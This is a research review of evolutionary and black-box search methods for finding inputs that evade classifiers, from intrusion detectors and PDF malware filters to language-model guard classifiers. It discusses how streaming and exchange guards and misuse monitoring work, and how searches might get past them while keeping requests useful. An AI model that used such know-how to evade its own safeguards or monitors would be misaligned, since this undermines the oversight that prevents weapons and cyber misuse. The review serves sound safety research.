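# Evolutionary search for inputs that evade guard classifiers, and the need to keep those inputs working

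## Classifiers that guard networks and language models, and how inputs evade them

Many computer systems use a trained classifier to label each input harmless or harmful, then block or report the inputs labelled harmful. An intrusion detector protects a computer network by reading records of traffic and raising an alarm when a record looks like an attack. A guard classifier protects a deployed language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by screening the requests people send, the answers the model writes, or both. The two kinds of classifier learn from labelled examples and make mistakes, and people can search for inputs that they mislabel.

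Security researchers have deliberately looked for such mistakes since at least 2004. Some use search methods modelled on evolution or on flocking animals, which try many changed versions of a harmful input and build on those that score as least suspicious. Researchers developed these methods on malicious files and network traffic. It is a newer question whether the methods are also a good way to test the guards of language models. The answer depends largely on the requirement that an input that gets past the guard must still do what its sender wanted.

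### What an intrusion detector reads

Older intrusion detectors apply rules that experts write by hand. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that designers added machine learning because such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion and take up analysts' time. Learned detectors seldom work on raw traffic. Other software first summarizes each connection as a row of numbers, which the detector takes as input.

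Much of this research relies on NSL-KDD, a public collection of labelled traffic in which each row has 41 entries. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, describe four groups of entries. The first records facts about the connection itself, such as its protocol, and the second marks signs in its content that hint at an attack. The third covers connections from the past two seconds that went to the same machine or the same service, and the fourth covers the past hundred connections in the same way. A detector labels each row normal or malicious, and many detectors also compute a probability on which the label is based.

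Attackers who send malicious traffic try to get it past the classifier. NSL-KDD has four types of attack: scanning a network for weak points, flooding a server until it stops responding, breaking in from outside, and gaining administrator rights from an ordinary user account. The dataset is old, and Alhajjar and colleagues warn that its normal traffic no longer resembles that of modern networks. They still used it in their experiments, along with the newer UNSW-NB15, because few public alternatives exist.

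### What a guard classifier reads

A guard classifier reads language and is usually a language model itself. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the category of the safety policy it violates. WildGuard, from 2024, checks the request for malicious intent and the answer for harm, and records whether the model refused. Both descriptions come from *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields.

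Labeling text only as safe or unsafe is crude because operators disagree about where harm begins. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) therefore adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Its policy also includes a jailbreak category, only for requests, which covers those written to override the model's restrictions.

Guards differ in how much of a conversation they read:

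- An **input classifier** reads the request before the model answers it.
- An **output classifier** reads the answer.
- An **exchange classifier** reads the answer together with the request that produced it.

Timing complicates the screening of answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and most products show the text as it appears. The operator can hold the answer back until the check finishes, and then the user waits. Or the operator can show it at once, and then harmful text may already be on the screen when the verdict arrives. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) sets out this dilemma. A streaming guard eases it by giving a verdict at every token. *FreoStream* (2026) has a compact definition:

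$$(r_t, a_t) = f(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $y_t$ is the newest token. The guard $f$ returns a judgement $r_t$ (safe or unsafe) and an action $a_t$ (continue or block).

The best-documented guards of this sort come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check a model's input and another to check its output as it streams. At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

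A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together, because an answer can look innocent alone and harmful beside its request. Reading everything twice takes a lot of computation, so a lighter first stage screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a more accurate second stage. In their final system the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The sender of a request can influence these numbers only indirectly.

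Who tries to evade a guard depends on the guard. Qwen3Guard's policy covers content from violence and self-harm to copyright, so its attackers include any user who wants something the operator forbids. In Anthropic's work, Sharma and colleagues focus on a narrower group, people without expert training who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers non-state actors who want help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. It lists monitoring as one of five safeguards in current use, alongside filtering of training data, further training of the finished model, access controls, and evaluation before release.

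### Evasion, and how much the searcher knows

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a trained classifier labels it harmless. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish it from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples the classifier learns from. The usual measure is the evasion rate, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier labels harmless. Some papers instead report the detection rate, the share it labels malicious. Since some malicious inputs pass unaltered, the evasion rate alone can overstate an attack's effect, so Lin and colleagues also report the relative fall in detection. If a detector catches 80% of the original attacks and 20% of the altered ones, the evasion rate has risen from 20% to 80%, and detection has fallen by three quarters.

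Biggio and Roli write an attack as an optimisation problem. For a single input $x$, and with their notation simplified, it reads:

$$\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \; f_{\text{harmless}}(x')$$

The searcher looks for a changed input $x'$ with the highest possible "harmless" score from the classifier, which serves as the search's **fitness score**. The set $\Phi(x)$ contains the changes the searcher may make, and it should include only those that keep the input working.

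Biggio and Roli argue that, in security, an evasive input need not be almost identical to the original, because an attacker gains more from making the classifier confidently wrong than from keeping the change small. The common assumption that the two must be nearly identical came from image research, which studied how small a change could mislead a network. Alhajjar and colleagues also reject this assumption for network traffic, where large changes go unnoticed because no human inspects the rows.

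Somebody who knows a classifier's internals can use calculus to work out which change raises the score fastest. **Black-box search** relies only on the classifier's outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish score-based attacks, in which the searcher receives the classifier's confidence, from decision-based attacks, in which the searcher receives only the final label. The difference is large for any method that works by gradual improvement, because with only labels, every candidate that fails looks equally bad.

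The term "black-box" can also understate what the searcher knows. Biggio and Roli point out that the searcher always knows what the classifier is for, has a fair idea of the data it was trained on, and must know roughly which properties of an input it uses, or no change would have any effect.

When the searcher can't run the search on the real classifier, they can build or borrow a substitute, called a **surrogate**, search on that, and then try the results on the real target. This works to the extent that evasive inputs transfer from one classifier to another, which they often do. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which separately trained models learned similar boundaries between classes, though how well an attack transfers also depends on the target's weaknesses and the surrogate's complexity.

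The search can take place in feature space or in input space. The **feature space** consists of the rows of numbers that a classifier computes from its inputs. The **input space**, which many papers call the problem space, consists of the real objects, such as packets, programs or sentences. Computing an object's row is routine, but finding an object that matches a given row is harder and sometimes impossible. A search in feature space can therefore find a row with an excellent fitness score that matches no traffic anyone could send. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies in which attack methods designed for images produced such infeasible examples on network data.

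### Three ways of producing candidates

A **genetic algorithm** keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many generations. For example, suppose the candidates are strings of six digits and the fitness score is the sum of the digits. The algorithm has no access to this rule and only receives a score for each string it submits.

| String | Fitness score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
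| 4 1 3 1 6 9 | 24 | 30% |
| 2 8 1 9 3 5 | 28 | 35% |
| 1 4 0 5 2 0 | 12 | 15% |
| 5 0 2 3 1 5 | 16 | 20% |

The first step is selection, which commonly works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice in proportion to its score, so good strings usually survive and poor ones sometimes do. Suppose the wheel lands on the first two strings. Crossover cuts both at the same random place, say after the fourth digit, and swaps the ends. One child is 2 8 1 9 6 9, with a score of 35, better than either parent. The other is 4 1 3 1 3 5, with a score of 17, worse than both. Mutation then changes a few digits at random. If it turns the third digit of the better child from 1 into 7, the score rises to 41, but a different mutation could just as well have lowered it. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out, and none of its steps require knowing that the score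 is the sum of the digits.

When the search targets an intrusion detector, a row of traffic statistics replaces the string, and the score is the detector's probability that the row is "benign". Alhajjar and colleagues start each population from one malicious row and random variations on it. Unlike the toy version, theirs draws parents at random and uses the roulette wheel afterwards to decide which candidates survive into the next generation. It also always keeps the best candidate found so far.

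**Particle swarm optimisation** has no parents or children. Each candidate is a point that moves through the space of possible inputs and remembers the best place it has visited, while the whole group shares the best place that any member has found. At every step a candidate at position $x$ updates its velocity $v$ and then moves:

$$v \leftarrow w\,v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

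Here $p$ is the candidate's own best position and $g$ is the group's. The weights $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how much the next step depends on the candidate's last step, its own best position and the group's best position, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers that keep the candidates from all moving the same way. Suppose a candidate is a single number, now at 10. Its last step was 2, its own best is 12 and the group's best is 20. With all weights at one half and the random factors left out, the next step is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, which moves the candidate to 17. This calculation requires subtracting one candidate from another, which is natural for traffic statistics but much less so for sentences.

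A **generative adversarial network**, or GAN, learns to produce candidates by training two neural networks against each other. In Lin and colleagues' system, the first network, the generator, takes a malicious row and random noise and returns an altered row. The second, the discriminator, is in effect a surrogate that learns to imitate the detector. It trains on the labels the detector gives to a batch of normal and altered rows, and it is updated throughout the attack. The generator then adjusts itself to lower the discriminator's estimate that its rows are attacks. It can use calculus to do this because the discriminator's internals are accessible, even though the detector's are not.

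Training a GAN requires a steady supply of labels from the detector, but the trained generator can then alter each new row in one pass. A genetic algorithm or a swarm, as Alhajjar and colleagues use them, starts again with every row. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, reduced this repeated work for malicious PDF files by storing the sequences of changes that had worked on one file and using them to seed the search on the next.

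### The input still has to work

Nothing built into the three methods preserves the input's function. In the toy problem, every string of digits is equally valid, but most random changes to malicious traffic or to a request break it. The **functionality constraint** requires that the changed input still do what its sender needs.

Altered attack traffic must still obey its protocol, or the receiving machine will discard the packets, and it must still carry out the attack. Alhajjar and colleagues illustrate the first requirement. The duration of a flow can change without harm, but changing the protocol entry from TCP to UDP, which has different rules for exchanging data, makes the transmission fail. Their searches therefore divide each row into a fixed part and a changeable part, alter only the changeable part, and rejoin the two before scoring. Lin and colleagues choose which entries to fix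 by type of attack. For a flooding attack, they leave the entries about the connection itself and about the past two seconds unchanged, reasoning that these express what the attack does.

Both are rules about rows in a table, whereas Xu and colleagues tested the actual file. They sent each altered PDF to the classifier and to what they call an oracle, a separate and slower check on whether the file still showed its malicious behaviour. A file counted as evasive only if it passed both. Researchers who study network traffic disagree about how far rules about rows can replace such a check.

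A request to a language model must also meet two conditions. The guarded model must understand it, and the answer must be useful to the person who asked. The second condition is hard to meet when the goal is serious. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without training can't tell good answers from bad ones, so they are helped only by answers that are reliable, detailed and correct across most of the questions in a long project. Bypassing a safeguard can also make the answers worse. Researchers call the share of a model's normal accuracy lost this way the jailbreak tax.

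Nobody can list which parts of a sentence are fixed and which can change. A request may keep its meaning when every word changes and lose it when only one does. Where an output or exchange classifier is in place, the guard also screens the answer, which the sender does not write. The traffic experiments have no close counterpart to this. A single request has to pass the first check, make sense to the model, and lead the model to write something that passes the second check and is still worth reading.

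### From spam filters to language models

Work on evading classifiers is usually traced to spam, though Vassilev and colleagues date its theoretical forerunners to 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get an email past the filters of the day, which added up a weight for each word. The message stayed readable, so this early work already met a mild form of the functionality constraint.

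Researchers initially hoped that more complex classifiers would resist evasion. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They attributed this to the detector being nonlinear. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy was suited to simpler, linear classifiers, so the test showed little about attacks designed for nonlinear ones. Biggio's group published such an attack the same year. Szegedy and colleagues then found a similar weakness in deep networks for recognising images, and their result drew far more attention than the earlier work on spam and malware.

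In 2016, Xu and colleagues used genetic programming to evade two PDF malware classifiers, one of which was Šrndić and Laskov's Hidost. Genetic programming is a relative of the genetic algorithm that works on tree-shaped structures, such as the inside of a PDF. The search found working evasive versions of all 500 malicious files in the study for both classifiers, which showed that the earlier resistance had been to only one particular strategy.

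For network traffic, Lin and colleagues reported in 2018 that their GAN had reduced detection rates to close to zero for several kinds of detector. In 2020, a West Point study by Alhajjar and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm and a GAN.

Guards for language models are much newer. Llama Guard dates from 2023, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, with its large-scale trials by paid human testers, from January 2025. By 2026 such guards were common in commercial products. In July Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. Guards are also beginning to screen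 across multiple requests. Later that month Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described a system in public testing that looks for misuse spread over many requests.

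## Three views on whether the methods carry over

The researchers who developed these search methods seldom wrote about language models, so most arguments about whether the methods carry over start from PDF files, phone apps or network traffic. Three views recur, and they differ over what limits an attacker. On the search view, the only limit is the quality of the search. On the function view, it is the need to keep the input working, and on the feedback view, it is the difficulty of learning anything from a deployed classifier.

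### The search view: evasion is the same problem everywhere

Xu and colleagues tested their method on PDF malware but present it as generic. It needs only the classifier's score and a rough idea of the features behind it. For each new domain somebody has to supply operators that change an input, a fitness function, and an oracle to confirm that the changed input still works. Given good operators and a good fitness function, they write, the method "could be applied to any security classifier". The argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

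1. If a classifier scores inputs, a search can build on the changes that improve the score.
2. Classifiers learn shallow regularities in their training data, so a harmful input has features that can change without making it harmless.
3. Rules about what may change shrink the set of candidates but seldom empty it.
4. So a search will find working evasive inputs in any domain where a trained classifier stands guard.

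Xu and colleagues give a good example of the second premise. One of their two target classifiers, PDFrate, relied heavily on the number of fonts in a file. Most malicious files in its training data had none because the attackers hadn't bothered to add any text. But adding fonts doesn't affect the malicious code. By analogy, a guard classifier that had learned the usual phrasing of harmful requests, rather than what makes them harmful, would have the same fault.

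Alhajjar and colleagues supply the third premise. Traffic records mix quantities with categories and yes-or-no entries, many entries depend on one another, and the attacker can't control some of them at all. It was therefore unclear whether these constrained domains are safer than images, where an attacker can alter every pixel. Alhajjar and colleagues set out to support the hypothesis that they are at least as vulnerable. (The paper twice uses "unconstrained" where its argument needs "constrained".) Their searches could change at most a quarter of the entries, yet they raised the evasion rate against most of the eleven classifiers tested. The searches didn't use seven of those classifiers to score candidates, so the result is also evidence of transfer.

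This result is weaker than the hypothesis. It shows that classifiers in a constrained domain can be vulnerable, but the experiment included no image classifier, so we can't tell whether they are as vulnerable as image classifiers. Nobody sent the altered traffic over a network, either.

The first premise also seems doubtful, since many classifiers return no score. But *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports evading the same two PDF classifiers that Xu and colleagues had attacked, without using the classifiers' scores. The search used its own measure of how close each candidate was to success. The paper describes the approach as domain agnostic.

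None of these three works makes a claim about language model guards. When Xu and colleagues discuss future applications, they mention only other malware classifiers, so the extension to guards rests on the word "any". They also caution that finding evasive inputs shows the classifier is weak, but if the search finds none, a better search or a skilled person might still succeed.

### The function view: most of the difficulty is in keeping the input working

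A search in feature space ends with a row, but an attacker needs a real object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what lies between the two. A real evasive object, they argue, has to meet four kinds of constraint:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain changes automatically, such as adding code to a program but not removing any.
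- **Preserved semantics:** the altered object must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide this for programs, so Pierazzi and colleagues define it relative to a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** a person who inspects the object should take it for a genuine one.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

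Meeting these constraints alters features that the attacker had no wish to alter. Let $z$ be the original object, $\varphi$ the function that computes its row of features, and $x = \varphi(z)$. A search on the table recommends a change $\delta$. The attacker then applies a real transformation $T$ to the object and gets

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the **side-effect features**. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features and calls any app with a total above zero malicious. An app scores 3, and the search finds a change worth −5, which would bring it to −2. To make that change in a working app, the attacker must also bring in supporting code. If the extra code adds 1, the app ends at −1 and passes. If it adds 4, the app ends at 2 and the detector catches it. For software the attacker usually can't calculate $\eta$ beforehand.

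Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working evasive object can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists. They also prove the reverse for cases where the attacker can turn every permitted feature vector into a valid object. That condition roughly holds for images, where each pixel can change independently, but not for programs. The share of inputs that have an evasive feature vector is therefore an upper limit on the share that have a working evasive version, which may be far lower.

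The ceiling holds only if the rules for changing rows allow every change that could be made to the real objects. For their older dataset, Alhajjar and colleagues let quantities rise but not fall, because they couldn't be sure that a decrease was feasible. Their search may have both missed possible attacks and counted impossible ones as successes.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) put the case more bluntly for network traffic in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. They call attacks on feature tables impractical because nobody can reverse the feature calculation, and they say that methods from computer vision, language processing and malware detection "cannot be directly applied". Their own attack still uses a GAN to propose evasive rows and a particle swarm to look for real traffic whose rows come close. They replayed the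 altered traffic on a test network to check that the attacks still worked. They object to where other researchers ran the search, not to the algorithms.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) add, in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, that an attacker could edit a row directly only by taking over the software that computes it. An attacker with that much control over a detector has easier ways to achieve their goal. Apruzzese and colleagues fear that the many published attacks could persuade defenders that learned detectors are generally unreliable, or lead them to spend money on threats no real attacker poses.

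None of this means that constrained domains are safe. Pierazzi and colleagues generated thousands of evasive Android apps under all four constraints, taking a few minutes for each. They dispute the inference that an evasive row of feature values implies a working attack.

Part of the argument does not apply to language. A search that edits sentences already works on the real object, so it has no row of feature values to turn back into a request. The framework of Pierazzi and colleagues allows for this. Their examples include an attack on text, and their definition of features covers the numbers that a neural network computes internally. The edited request must still keep its meaning and usefulness, but their evidence on that requirement comes from Android apps.

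The nearest equivalent for language models is a draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It rates a technique as less useful to an attacker if only some of its outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which, because the attacker then has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The scale is a grading rule and doesn't measure how often bypasses have this defect.

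### The feedback view: a classifier in use gives little away, and searching is visible

An early version of the idea concerned PDF malware. In 2014, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* observed that most successful attacks had assumed full knowledge of the model. It raised the argument that defenders could protect a classifier well enough by leaking less knowledge about it and responding early to attempts to exploit that knowledge. The paper left this open because nobody knew how much an outsider could learn about a classifier in real use.

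Apruzzese and colleagues apply the idea to networks. A black-box search needs many outputs from its target. An intrusion detector sends its alerts to an administrator's console, where the attacker can't see them, so the attacker has to infer the detector's decision from what the defenders do next, which may take a long time. Each probe also adds suspicious traffic that other defences may detect. An attacker can spread the probes over days or weeks, but that makes the campaign more expensive and gives the defenders more time. They conclude that the most realistic attacker gets no feedback from the detector.

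They allow three exceptions. The detector may be connected to a system that blocks traffic automatically, the attacker may get into its logs, or the attacker may buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, find that much later work still assumes the attacker has unrestricted access to the detector's outputs. But they also designed an attack that needs very little contact with the detector, and they report that it works.

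A guard classifier is closer to the first exception than to the rule, because the sender normally finds out when a request is blocked and so learns at least the classifier's label. The other half of the argument may carry over better, since every attempt passes through the operator's own system.

In this case, unlike the other two, the claims come from organisations that work on language models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), research involving the UK AI Security Institute, reports attacks that succeeded against deployed safeguards. It concludes that effective defence requires monitoring batches of interactions, because judging each one individually is not enough. The case for language models therefore rests more on their exposure to attack than on how little a guard reveals.

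Anthropic's design aims fit this view. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it expected people to find new jailbreaks. It announced that it would make the model harder to jailbreak, detect jailbreaks when they happened, and use what it found to retrain the classifiers. These measures targeted universal jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of weapons-related information, and Anthropic said outright that they did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks. By that standard, a single request that evades the classifiers does not count as a failure. Anthropic's safeguards plan pairs the guards that block in real time with more powerful offline classifiers that look for attempts as well as successes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also widened what it calls the safety margin, so that a request about cybersecurity has to look clearly safe to pass, which means that more harmless requests are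 blocked too.

Somebody who holds this view will want to measure effort, because an evasion rate alone doesn't measure how much work each success took. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates one approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In this one, a hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort evasion takes, and feeds the estimate into a model of how many would-be misusers that effort would deter. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presents the approach as one of several ways to connect safeguard tests to deployment decisions.

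These sources don't fully support the view. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* calls batch monitoring necessary, but that doesn't mean it is sufficient. A company's design aims are also no evidence that its monitoring catches a patient searcher.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the three views address different questions, and all three could be right about the same guard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with unlimited access to the guard's scores searches for evasive versions of 100 blocked requests. The search finds versions of 90 that evade the guard, but only 30 of those still produce a useful answer. An outsider who runs the same search on the live product gets 5 of those 30 before the operator closes the account. The search view is about the 90 that evade the guard, the function view is about the drop to 30,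 and the feedback view is about the further drop to 5.

People who hold these views accept many of one another's points. Xu and colleagues agreed that the inputs must keep working, so they built an oracle into their method to check this. They also accept that hiding the classifier's scores or adding noise to them might make the method infeasible, but reply that an attacker can search on a surrogate. They assume that the operator doesn't adapt the classifier in response to the search. Pierazzi and colleagues recommend searching feature tables first, because if no row evades the classifier, there is no point in looking for an object that does. Apruzzese and colleagues hold both the function view and the feedback view.

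Researchers also disagree about how much the attacker in a test should know. Pierazzi and colleagues give their attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, following an old principle of cryptography that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Apruzzese and colleagues call that much knowledge unrealistic. Lack of feedback is no obstacle for a developer testing its own guard, since it can read every score and won't have its account closed. The feedback view then affects how to interpret the result, which describes a worst case and may be far from what an outsider could do.

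### The four points on which they part

If fitness scores guide the search, a genetic algorithm or a swarm algorithm should clearly beat random changes that use the same number of queries. That result would support the strong form of the search view, that these particular methods are worth carrying over. If random changes do about as well, the classifiers were weak. Evasive inputs might still be very common, but there would be little reason to prefer evolutionary search for finding them, and any limits on evasion would have to come from the need to keep the inputs working or from restricted feedback.

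For traffic and programs, the informative comparison starts from the same malicious inputs and measures evasion twice, once for altered rows of data and once for altered objects that somebody has run to check that they still work. A small difference would favour the search view, and a large one would favour the function view. If a longer search closes the gap, a determined attacker can evade the classifier with working inputs by searching for longer.

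**Loss of function in language.** Results from Android apps and network packets cannot settle this question, because here a model writes the useful part. A fair test has to record both whether the guard let the exchange through and how much accuracy the answer lost (the jailbreak tax). A tax close to zero would support the search view, while a large one would support the function view, especially if it is largest on the long technical tasks that developers fear most.

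Tests of the searcher's feedback would vary what it sees, from full scores to labels alone to nothing, and count the queries made before the operator notices. The feedback view predicts that success falls sharply as feedback gets poorer, or that operators catch the search early. The search view would be stronger if inputs found on a surrogate worked on the real guard after only a few tries. Success without scores, as in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, would answer only half of the objection, because a search with poorer feedback may need more queries, and each query gives the operator another chance to notice.

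## Whether evolutionary search does better than simpler search

Alhajjar and colleagues compared evolutionary search with random change on intrusion detectors and found that random change came close to matching it. On classifiers not used to score the candidates, random change beat the particle swarm on both datasets and narrowly beat the genetic algorithm on one. Later comparisons on text, programs and mobile networks have produced conflicting results, often because the competing searches had different budgets or could make different changes.

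### The West Point experiment

Alhajjar and colleagues took every malicious row from the test sets of NSL-KDD (12,828 rows) and UNSW-NB15 (45,328 rows). They altered the rows with a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimization and a GAN, and used random changes as a baseline. Then they ran eleven classifiers on the altered rows and counted how many passed as normal.

Four of the eleven classifiers supplied the fitness score by voting: a support vector machine, a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The vote averages the probabilities they give to "benign". If they give 90%, 80%, 60% and 10%, the row scores 60%, even though one classifier rates it as very likely an attack. Labels from the vote also helped to train the GAN's discriminator. The other seven classifiers, including a random forest, a neural network and a gradient-boosting model, only classified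 the finished rows.

The baseline chose up to 15 changeable entries at random in each row and raised them by random amounts. It did this 250 times per row and kept the version that scored best with the vote. The evolutionary searches could try far more candidates. The swarm could try up to 20,000, with 200 members and at most 100 rounds, and the genetic algorithm had a population of 100 and at most 1,000 generations. Both stopped once the score was barely improving, so they may have used only a small part of this allowance.

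The table gives average evasion rates in percent. The figures for all eleven classifiers come directly from the paper. The other columns are calculated from its tables of results for individual classifiers.

| Method | NSL-KDD, all 11 | NSL-KDD, 4 voters | NSL-KDD, 7 others | UNSW-NB15, all 11 | UNSW-NB15, 4 voters | UNSW-NB15, 7 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.8 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
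| Particle swarm | 57.1 | 80.9 | 43.5 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 56.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.9 | 87.2 | 53.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 | 67.3 |
| GAN | 66.4 | 68.7 | 65.1 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 56.2 |
| Random change | 58.3 | 71.8 | 50.6 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 67.7 |

On NSL-KDD, for example, the genetic algorithm's evasion rates against the seven classifiers outside the vote were 46.41, 77.87, 6.46, 24.46, 97.18, 67.78 and 56.15%, an average of 53.8%. Its average against the four voters was 87.2%, so the published average of 65.9% combines two very different results.

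Over all eleven classifiers, the genetic algorithm beat random change by about 8 points on NSL-KDD and 10 on UNSW-NB15. Over the seven classifiers outside the vote, it beat random change by only 3 points on NSL-KDD and trailed it by half a point on UNSW-NB15. The swarm trailed random change by 7 points on NSL-KDD and 11 on UNSW-NB15. The GAN was well ahead of random change on NSL-KDD and well behind it on UNSW-NB15.

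These averages also hide large differences between datasets. Against the neural network, the genetic algorithm reached 78% on NSL-KDD, compared with 39% for random change, but on UNSW-NB15 it reached 39%, compared with 55% for random change. The tables give one figure for each combination of method and classifier and don't show how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated, so a difference of a few points means little.

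### Why random change came so close

Part of the explanation is that the baseline also used the fitness score to guide its search. It kept the best of 250 randomly changed versions, but without crossover or velocities. The experiment therefore compares a crude use of the score with two elaborate ones, and doesn't measure how well random changes do without selection.

Some classifiers were also so easy to evade that they didn't help in comparing the methods, since a better search can gain little when nearly any permitted change works. All four methods got more than 90% of the rows past the decision tree on both datasets. On UNSW-NB15, they all got more than 97% past gradient boosting and past bagging, which combines many models trained on random samples of the data.

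The choice of score probably mattered most. A longer search gets better at whatever the score rewards, which here was fooling four particular classifiers. This can make attacks easier for other classifiers to detect. On NSL-KDD, the gradient-boosting model, which was not one of the four, let through 32% of the unmodified attacks, but only 6% after the genetic algorithm had altered them and 1% after the swarm had. Random changes left the figure at 33%. Alhajjar and colleagues attribute part of the evolutionary methods' success to testing on classifiers that included the four used for scoring.

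In the table, the seven outside classifiers represent the case of an attacker who searches on a surrogate and hopes that the result transfers. The columns for the four voters are closer to the case of a developer who tests its own guard and can take scores directly from it. In those columns, the genetic algorithm beat random change by 15 points on NSL-KDD and by 30 on UNSW-NB15. It may have needed many more candidates to do so, and the experiment can't show how much of the lead would remain if random change could try as many.

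### Algorithm, space and budget

Research on ordinary text classifiers ran into the same difficulty. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, argue that papers on new attacks often credit the search algorithm with gains that come from elsewhere. They separate three elements of a search:

- **Search algorithm:** the procedure that decides which candidates to try next.
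- **Search space:** all the candidates that the rules permit. For text, the rules say which words may replace which, and how close the new text must stay to the original.
- **Query budget:** how many times the search may consult the classifier.

Search spaces for text are very large. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ permitted substitutes, the number of altered versions is

$$(T+1)^W - 1,$$

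because each word can stay or take one of $T$ other forms, and one of the combinations is the original text. Ten words with four substitutes each already give 9,765,624 versions. No search can try them all on a text of normal length, so the algorithm has to choose.

Yoo and colleagues compared ten search methods in the same search spaces. They tested no guards, only classifiers that detected whether a film or business review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. One of the simpler methods was **beam search**, which scores every version of the text that differs by one word, keeps the best few (eight in the widest setting), and repeats the process by changing one more word in each. **Greedy search** does the same but keeps only the best version. The comparison also included a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, each with 60 candidates and at most 20 rounds. In this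 swarm, each candidate changes by taking words from its own best version and the group's.

The swarm and the widest beam search succeeded most often. On average, the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search and had a 1.2% higher success rate. That average leaves out one extreme case, in which the swarm made 1,248 queries and beam search made 18 for the same success rate. Including that case raises the query ratio to 10.8. The genetic algorithm did worse, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 scenarios and succeeding more often in only one.

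The swarm's lead is small on average but larger on long texts. On Yelp reviews, under the strictest rules, it succeeded on 47.2% of the texts against a classifier built on the language model BERT, while beam search succeeded on 42.7%. The swarm made about 20,000 queries per success, compared with about 5,500 for beam search. The extra successes may justify the extra queries for somebody who can query a classifier freely. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries, the genetic algorithm and the swarm did worse than the simpler methods on both sets of reviews.

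The rules made a much bigger difference than the algorithm. On the same reviews and the same classifier, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts when substitutes came from a table of similar words with a strict limit on similarity. It succeeded on 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a dictionary of word meanings, without that particular limit. This is a change of 54 points with the algorithm held fixed. Within the stricter space, the best and the worst of the ten methods were only 17 points apart. (Whether human readers agree that the swapped words keep the meaning is another matter.)

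Algorithms can't be ranked by their success rates if they searched different spaces. Suppose a new method evades a classifier on 60 texts out of 100 and an older one on 40, but the new method could use any loosely related word and the older one only close synonyms. Limited to close synonyms, the new method might succeed on only 35 texts and be the worse algorithm. Yoo and colleagues describe a real case in which the inventors of a sampling method declared it superior to a genetic algorithm, although the genetic algorithm had to keep the meaning of the text and the sampling method did not.

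The West Point comparison avoids this fault because all four methods could change only the entries on the same list, whatever that list's weaknesses. The problem with the comparison is its budget.

### When the rules leave little to search

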